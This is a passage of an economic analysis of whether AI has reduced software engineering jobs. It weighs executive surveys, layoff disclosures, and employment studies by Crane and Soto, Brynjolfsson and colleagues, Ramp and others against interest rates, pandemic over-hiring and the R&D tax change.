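In a survey that the interviewing company Karat published in October 2026, 90 percent of American technology leaders said they were using AI to increase output without reducing their engineering headcount. Three-quarters of leaders worldwide thought a strong engineer was worth at least three times her pay, according to Karat's *AI Is Making Top Engineers More Valuable* (2026). Karat earns its money when companies recruit engineers, so it benefits from this message. The second result is also a weaker reason to hire than it seems, because the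 average engineer at the example firm brought in 2.6 times her cost even when hiring another wasn't worthwhile.

Companies that attribute extra hiring to AI are harder to find. One is P3 Adaptive, the consulting firm that found developers too expensive until AI made them more productive. AWS and Anthropic are deploying thousands of specialised engineers for a different reason, to prove to customers that AI is worth the investment (Hale, 2026, *Thousands of specialized engineers deployed by AWS, Anthropic*). AI creates these jobs because customers need help with a new product (a higher c), which can happen even if no engineer becomes more productive. Both companies sell AI, so other employers shouldn't expect to need engineers for the same reason.

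### Surveys and layoff notices

Executives seem to be acting on forecasts as much as on results. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, in which 21 percent said they had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and 39 percent said they had made small or moderate ones. Only 2 percent said they had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use.

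Narayanan and Kapoor think executives have believed misleading stories about AI replacing workers. Some of the slowdown in hiring could still be sensible, because a firm that expects to need fewer engineers next year has good reason not to recruit this year, and it can reduce headcount by leaving vacancies empty. Large layoffs are harder to defend this way, because the firm could wait to see whether the gains arrive. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says that when he asks companies preparing such layoffs whether they have a tested AI system ready to do the work, nine times out of ten they don't.

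Cutting staff doesn't seem to raise the return on AI, either. Allstacks' *The AI Headcount Trap* (2026) describes a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. About 80 percent of the organisations that were testing or using autonomous AI had reduced their workforce. Those with high returns on AI had made cuts about as often as those with modest or negative returns. Allstacks sells software to engineering managers and uses the result to argue against cutting engineers, but the survey covers all kinds of staff. The comparison also can't show how the same companies would have done without the cuts.

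American employers cited AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced between January and November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Giella 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). That was 21 percent of the 2026 total. Cuts for all reasons fell by 41 percent, to 692,510, but those in the technology industry rose by 16 percent, to 178,450 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). These are planned cuts to jobs of every kind, so the number of engineers among them is unknown.

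The count also depends on the reasons employers choose to give. In another survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59 percent of American hiring managers admitted that they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because that explanation is received better than financial trouble. According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger itself and the labour-data company Lightcast want layoff plans to name the work that AI changes.

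New York's official records, by contrast, show almost no mass layoffs attributed to automation. The state requires large employers to file a notice before a mass layoff, and in March 2025 it added a checkbox for layoffs to which "technological innovation or automation" had contributed. Employers that tick it must name the technology. In almost a year, the state received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, and no employer ticked the box, according to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. Those employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which have all discussed adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). By late May 2026 one company had ticked the box, the state's labour department told Narayanan and Kapoor. It was Nespresso,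 whose notice covered 46 workers.

According to the National Law Review, either AI is causing almost no mass layoffs in New York or employers aren't reporting the ones it causes. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that the state has given no clear guidance on what counts as an AI layoff or on whether employers must answer. A company may also want investors to think it is ahead of its competitors in AI, but not want to tell a government department in a legal filing that software replaced its staff.

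Even honest filings would miss most of what Raymond and Dillon measured, because a firm files nothing when it decides not to advertise a job. Newer laws mostly have the same gap. Connecticut began requiring employers to disclose AI-related layoffs in October 2026, and California will do so from July 2027. A bill that was awaiting the New York governor's signature in August would go further by making private employers report how AI is affecting their workforce and business practices, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Depending on what they have to include, these reports could be the first official record of companies' decisions not to hire engineers.

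## Software employment across firms and the whole economy

When firms decide not to create jobs, employment grows more slowly than it otherwise would, so household surveys and payroll records can indirectly reveal jobs that were never advertised. Economists have used both sources to study software jobs since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their main results range from about half a million missing jobs to a 10 percent rise in staff at firms that spend heavily on AI.

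### Growth slowed, but jobs did not fall

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto (2026) track the employment of "coders" using the monthly household survey from which the US government calculates the unemployment rate. They define coders as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, according to a Labor Department database. The group includes database administrators, web developers and some scientists as well as software developers. At about 5.7 million people, it is more than three times the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of software developers.

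Coder employment grew by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT and about 1.0 percent a year afterwards. A firm with 100 engineers that grows at 4.9 percent has 115 after three years, while one that grows at 1.0 percent has 103. The slower firm ends up with 12 fewer engineers without cutting any jobs. If about 23 engineers leave each year, as at the firms Raymond and Dillon studied, the faster firm hires about 28 people in its first year and the slower one about 24. Current employees may not notice the difference, but graduates looking for a job find 14 percent fewer openings.

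Continued growth doesn't show that η is above 1, either. In the formulas, headcount is proportional to c^η × A^(η−1), so its yearly growth is roughly

η × (growth in c) + (η − 1) × (growth in A)

Suppose η is 0.5 and the value of every feature rises by 9.8 percent a year because more people use software. If A doesn't change, headcount grows by 4.9 percent a year. If AI raises A by 7.8 percent a year, headcount growth falls to 1.0 percent. AI then reduces the need for engineers every year, but their number still rises. Headcount would also grow by 1.0 percent a year if A didn't change and growth in the value of features slowed to 2 percent a year for reasons unrelated to AI.

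To separate these explanations, Crane and Soto compared job growth for coders with growth for their colleagues in the same industries. If half of all coders worked in banking, where other jobs grew by 2 percent, and half in software publishing, where other jobs grew by 4 percent, the benchmark for coders would be 3 percent. A slump across a whole industry lowers this benchmark too, so any remaining shortfall is specific to coders. By this measure, coder growth was about 3.2 percentage points a year lower after ChatGPT's release, or roughly 500,000 jobs over three years.

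Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, since many of those workers would have found work in other occupations. They ran the same test on the occupations least exposed to AI and found no consistent slowdown. A shortfall of 3.0 points a year also appeared in industries that employ few coders.

The estimate has weaknesses. When Crane and Soto made the group of coders a quarter larger or smaller, about half of the results lost statistical significance, though nearly all still pointed to a slowdown. The timing is also unclear. A statistical test for breaks in the trend placed the break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, but the gap between coders and the benchmark did not widen significantly until mid-2024.

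The benchmark probably grows too fast. Crane and Soto's coefficients imply that colleagues' jobs in coder-heavy industries grew by nearly 6 percent a year after ChatGPT. Employers' own reports, which cover far more people, show total employment in those industries shrinking by about 1 percent a year. This error would not affect the 3.2 points if it were the same size before and after ChatGPT, but nobody has shown that it was the same.

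### Workers aged 22 to 25

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found a much larger effect on young people. They used payroll records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, and divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations. The estimate controls for anything that affected a whole firm in a given month, such as a drop in its sales.

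In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the records to June 2026 and switched to a simpler measure. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (89 versus 110, with November 2022 set to 100). On the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

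Unlike the coder figures, this is a fall in the number of jobs. But the group makes up less than 10 percent of the workers in the sample. Employment rose by about 6 percent across the firms and by about 4 percent in the most exposed occupations. If ten of the example firm's 100 engineers were aged 22 to 25, a 19 percent shortfall would be about two people.

Young workers' employment fell behind because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left. Departures fell at least as much in jobs exposed to AI as in other jobs. Raymond and Dillon found the same pattern at firms that adopted Copilot.

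Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also used data on what people ask Claude to do, separating requests to carry out a task from requests for help with it. Young people's employment was about 10 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in the automation of an occupation's tasks. For workers over 40, employment was slightly higher where people mostly used AI as a helper. This pattern would be hard to explain if rising interest rates or remote work had caused the decline.

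Adjusting for education weakens the result most. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates made almost no difference, but adjusting for its share of college graduates cut the gap to about 9 points. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be hurting them because it has absorbed what colleges teach, and the data can't separate these explanations. The gap between exposed and other jobs also fluctuated before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. For these reasons, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

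The gap also remains when computer occupations and technology firms are excluded, so it is evidence about office work in general and only partly about software.

### Firms that spend more on AI

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) reports the most optimistic result, using Ramp's payment records linked to Revelio Labs' employment data for 21,559 American firms. It counts a firm as an AI adopter once the firm has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Among the third of adopters that spent the most per employee in those first months, headcount over the two years after adoption was on average 10.2 percent higher than at firms that would become equally heavy users but hadn't adopted yet. Entry-level headcount was 12 percent higher, and the number of engineers about 7 percent higher. The other two-thirds of adopters showed no detectable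 change in any of these measures.

Only 1,664 of the study's 21,559 firms were heavy adopters, with an average of 27 employees, so the study is narrower than its total sample suggests. They spent about $34 per employee a month in their first three months of use, which is heavy only compared with the $2.78 that lighter users spent.

Based on the sample averages, the heavy adopters employed about 12,800 engineers in total before adoption and the light adopters about 210,000. A 7 percent rise at the heavy adopters would add about 900 engineers. The estimated 0.4 percent fall at the light adopters is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it would remove about 840. These totals are rough because the study gives each firm equal weight, but they show that growth at very small firms is a poor guide to the total number of engineering jobs.

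Heavy adopters were also growing quickly before they bought AI. The median heavy adopter had grown by 8.9 percent in the previous year, against 1.6 percent at firms that never adopted. Kharazian and his co-authors therefore compare early adopters with later ones. But a start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire in the same quarter. It would then grow faster than a start-up that raises money a year later, even if the tools had no effect. About a third of all adopters had venture capital backing, compared with a tenth of other firms.

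The study's own check suggests that some of this problem remains. Before adoption, early and later adopters should have been growing at the same rate. For heavy users' total headcount, 3 of the 11 months tested showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about one such month in every two checks of this kind. The estimate for engineers was cleaner, with a significant difference in only one of the 11 months. The size of the later gains is also suspicious. By the eighteenth month, headcount was about 32 percent higher, a large effect to attribute to tools that initially cost a few hundred dollars per employee a year.

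Ramp also has a commercial interest in the result. Two of the three researchers work there, and the company gains when its customers grow and spend more. In a newsletter titled *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, Kharazian (2026) told business owners who had tried AI without seeing gains to "keep at it". The evidence does not fully support that advice, since two-thirds of adopters saw no gain in headcount.

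### More work for the firm, fewer tasks for some workers

Adopting AI can raise a firm's demand for workers by making the whole firm more productive, and lower it by taking over some of their tasks. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) tried to measure the two effects separately in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, using 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries.

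They counted a company as an AI adopter if its job advertisements involved the use of generative AI, and compared foreign affiliates of adopters with similar affiliates of other companies. This helps with the problem in the Ramp study, because a multinational's decision to adopt AI probably depends less on the hiring plans of any one foreign subsidiary.

The share of junior staff at the adopters' affiliates fell, mainly because the affiliates employed more senior people. For example, if an office with 30 junior and 70 senior employees adds 10 senior ones, the junior share drops from 30 to 27 percent, although no junior has lost a job. Chandar and Klein Teeselink also found signs of modest growth in total employment and productivity, which they call suggestive.

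*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of American firms, found the same two opposing effects. It used data from 2010 to 2023, so it mostly measured older kinds of AI. When a firm adopted AI that could do more of an occupation's tasks, that occupation's share of the firm's jobs fell by about 14 percent for each standard deviation of exposure. When the AI affected only some of the tasks, workers shifted to the others, and the share rose by about 8 percent for each standard deviation.

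Firms that used AI grew faster than firms that didn't. This growth was enough to slightly raise the most exposed jobs' share of national employment, even though their share fell within the firms that adopted AI.

### Why the signs differ

Many studies compare firms that bought AI with firms that didn't. Raymond and Dillon tested this method on their own data before turning to contract dates. They compared firms that had adopted Copilot by June 2025 with firms that hadn't, before and after November 2022. Technical hiring at the adopters fell 10.1 percent relative to the other firms, while technical headcount rose 6.7 percent. The same data can therefore be used to claim either that AI reduces employment or that it increases it.

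Neither number measures Copilot's effect, because the adopters had hired unusually fast in 2021. Suppose a firm with 100 engineers loses two a month and hires four. After a year it has 124. It then cuts hiring to two a month, so headcount stays at 124. Its hiring has fallen by half, but its headcount is 11 percent above the previous year's average of about 112. Both changes come from the end of the hiring boom and could occur even if the firm had never used AI. When Raymond and Dillon aligned firms by the month each bought Copilot, they also found that hiring fell, by 5.1 percent, while technical headcount rose, by 1.8 percent. Their contract-date method, which avoids this problem, found lower hiring and no detectable change in headcount.

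The difference from the Ramp study probably comes partly from the size of the firms. Raymond and Dillon's firms averaged about 8,300 employees, while Ramp's heavy adopters averaged 27. A small company can double its sales by taking a few customers from larger rivals. The employment data don't explain the difference, since Revelio Labs supplied them to both studies.

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers remove the effect of extra demand from their comparisons. If cheaper features bring a software company more customers, it also hires more salespeople and support staff. Crane and Soto's benchmark then rises along with the number of coders, and the gain disappears from the comparison. They illustrate this with bank tellers. Cash machines took over much of the tellers' work, and the number of tellers fell far behind other banking jobs. It still stayed roughly level for years, partly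 because branches became cheaper and banks opened more of them.

The table shows what each comparison can say about η.

| Study | Comparison | Result | What it implies about η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane and Soto | Coders with colleagues in the same industries | Growth 3.2 points a year lower | Little, because extra demand raises both groups |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young workers in exposed jobs with those in other jobs | 19% below | Little, because total employment can grow while one age group shrinks |
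| Kharazian and colleagues | Heavy AI users with firms that adopted later | Engineers up about 7% | About 1.5 for one small firm, if AI caused the growth |
| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | Affiliates of AI adopters with similar affiliates | Signs of modest growth | Perhaps a little above 1 for one firm |
| Raymond and Dillon | Firms past a contract review with firms still waiting | Technical hires 7.6% lower | Below 1 at large firms |

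The figure of 1.5 comes from the headcount formula, A^(η−1), with A = 1.14 taken from Chen and Stratton, who detected no effect on employment. A larger A would bring the figure closer to 1. The firm-level estimates all include customers taken from rivals, so η for the whole market is probably lower.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and taxes

The raw slowdown in coder employment growth, from 4.9 to 1.0 percent a year, includes the effect of extra demand as well as everything else that changed in 2022.

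American interest rates began to rise in March of that year, the same month technical hiring began to fall. Higher rates reduce the value of software projects because a firm pays its engineers now and earns the money back over several years. If a feature brings in $12,500 a year for five years, that income is worth about $58,900 today at an interest rate of 2 percent and about $51,300 at 7 percent, or 13 percent less. This lowers c in the formulas by 13 percent, which reduces the best headcount by 13 percent if η is 1 and by about 7 percent if η is 0.5. Coder employment after three years of slower growth was about 11 percent below its old path, so interest rates alone could account for a large part of the gap.

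Hiring also fell sharply at firms that never adopted Copilot, the leading AI tool. In Raymond and Dillon's sample, monthly hires at these firms fell from 2.7 to 1.8 percent of staff between January 2022 and December 2024. Some of their engineers may have used ChatGPT on their own, but this seems unlikely to explain a one-third drop.

Over-hiring during the pandemic is another likely cause. The table shows yearly growth in total employment, which Crane and Soto calculated from employers' reports.

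| Industry | Before the pandemic | February 2020 to October 2022 | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private employers | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Industries with many coders | 3.8% | 4.7% | −1.0% |
| Computer systems design | 3.3% | 3.9% | −1.3% |
| Software publishers | 8.8% | 10.4% | 0.1% |

Software publishers grew even faster during the pandemic than before it, while employment in the rest of the economy slowed. Fast-growing industries usually slow down, and Crane and Soto found that employment in coder-heavy industries was almost exactly what one would expect from their earlier growth. That fits a return to normal after a hiring spree, but the explanation becomes less convincing with each further year without growth, since the excess staff should eventually run out.

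Crane and Soto's comparison with colleagues in the same industry should remove the effects of interest rates and over-hiring if both affect all jobs in that industry equally. But a company that expected a boom in online services probably over-hired engineers more than accountants, and later had more surplus engineers. If so, some of the 3.2 points reflects the end of the boom.

The tax change affected engineers in particular. Until 2022, American companies could deduct the full cost of research and development, including developers' salaries, in the year they paid it. From 2022, a law passed in 2017 required them to spread the deduction for domestic work over five years. Suppose the example firm had sales of $25 million, paid its engineers $20 million and had other costs of $5 million. It made no profit, so under the old rule it owed no tax. In the first year of the new rule it could deduct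 only 10 percent of the engineers' pay, or $2 million, because the five years started at the middle of the tax year. It therefore owed 21 percent tax on $18 million of profit it hadn't made. That tax, about $3.8 million, would have paid for about 19 engineers.

The burden shrinks as deductions from earlier years accumulate, and after about five years a firm of constant size deducts the full $20 million again. Crane and Soto cite one study that found the rule reduced research spending and another, with a broader sample, that found no reduction in companies' own research. They also think the rule should matter less in industries with few coders, but they still found a slowdown there. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025, so this cause should be weaker now.

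The case for AI as a further cause rests mainly on timing. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors point out that the gap for young workers kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. An aftereffect of the pandemic should have faded by then.

Nobody has established how much of the raw slowdown AI explains, and the implied η depends heavily on that share. The table applies the headcount formula to a slowdown of 3.9 points a year over three years, using an output gain of 1.14 and, for comparison, 1.3.

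| Share of the slowdown due to AI | η if A is 1.14 | η if A is 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Half | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| A quarter | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| None | 1 | 1 |

η can be above 1 only if AI has added coding jobs, which means growth would have slowed even more without it. That is possible, given how much hiring fell at firms without Copilot. The table could also understate η if managers have stopped hiring because of gains they expect but haven't yet seen, a possibility Crane and Soto also raise.

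### The job market in late 2026

Software job listings have stopped falling but have not returned to their earlier level. Openings for software developers on the job site Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023, stayed mostly flat from 2024 and had begun to edge up by early 2026, according to Crane and Soto. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (October 2026) reports that US software listings had risen by 15 percent, led by senior and AI-related jobs. A 15 percent rise from half the earlier level would bring listings to only 57.5 percent of that level.

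The same article puts the fall in young developers' employment at 20 percent, close to the 19 percent gap that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found for young workers in all exposed jobs. Job listings can rise while young developers' employment falls, because a listing for a senior engineer creates no opening for a graduate.

*State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reported in November that demand for engineers had stalled. Lenny Rachitsky, who writes a newsletter for product managers, combined data on job openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide with records of Americans changing jobs. Demand was stronger for product managers, who decide what to build, and at a record low for designers. He also found that the technology job market was growing quickly, but mostly outside software. If AI has moved the bottleneck from writing code to deciding what to build, firms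 should want more product managers, though a single report can't establish that this is the reason.

Across the wider economy, American employers had 7.7 million openings in October 2026, the most in over two years, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Job openings reach 7.7M, most in 2-plus years* (2026). Finance, insurance and health care advertised more jobs. A general shortage of vacancies is therefore a poor explanation for the stall in engineering at the end of 2026, although it may have been a good one in 2023.

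The unemployment rate for recent graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), which thinks AI may be partly responsible.

Job listings are a weaker guide to hiring than they used to be. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors cite evidence that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs they don't seriously intend to fill, so a 15 percent rise in listings may mean a smaller rise in hires. Official employment figures are more reliable but slower. The government's large survey of employers on jobs by occupation combines three years of responses in each release, so it will take time to show whether the number of software developers started to rise or fall in 2026.
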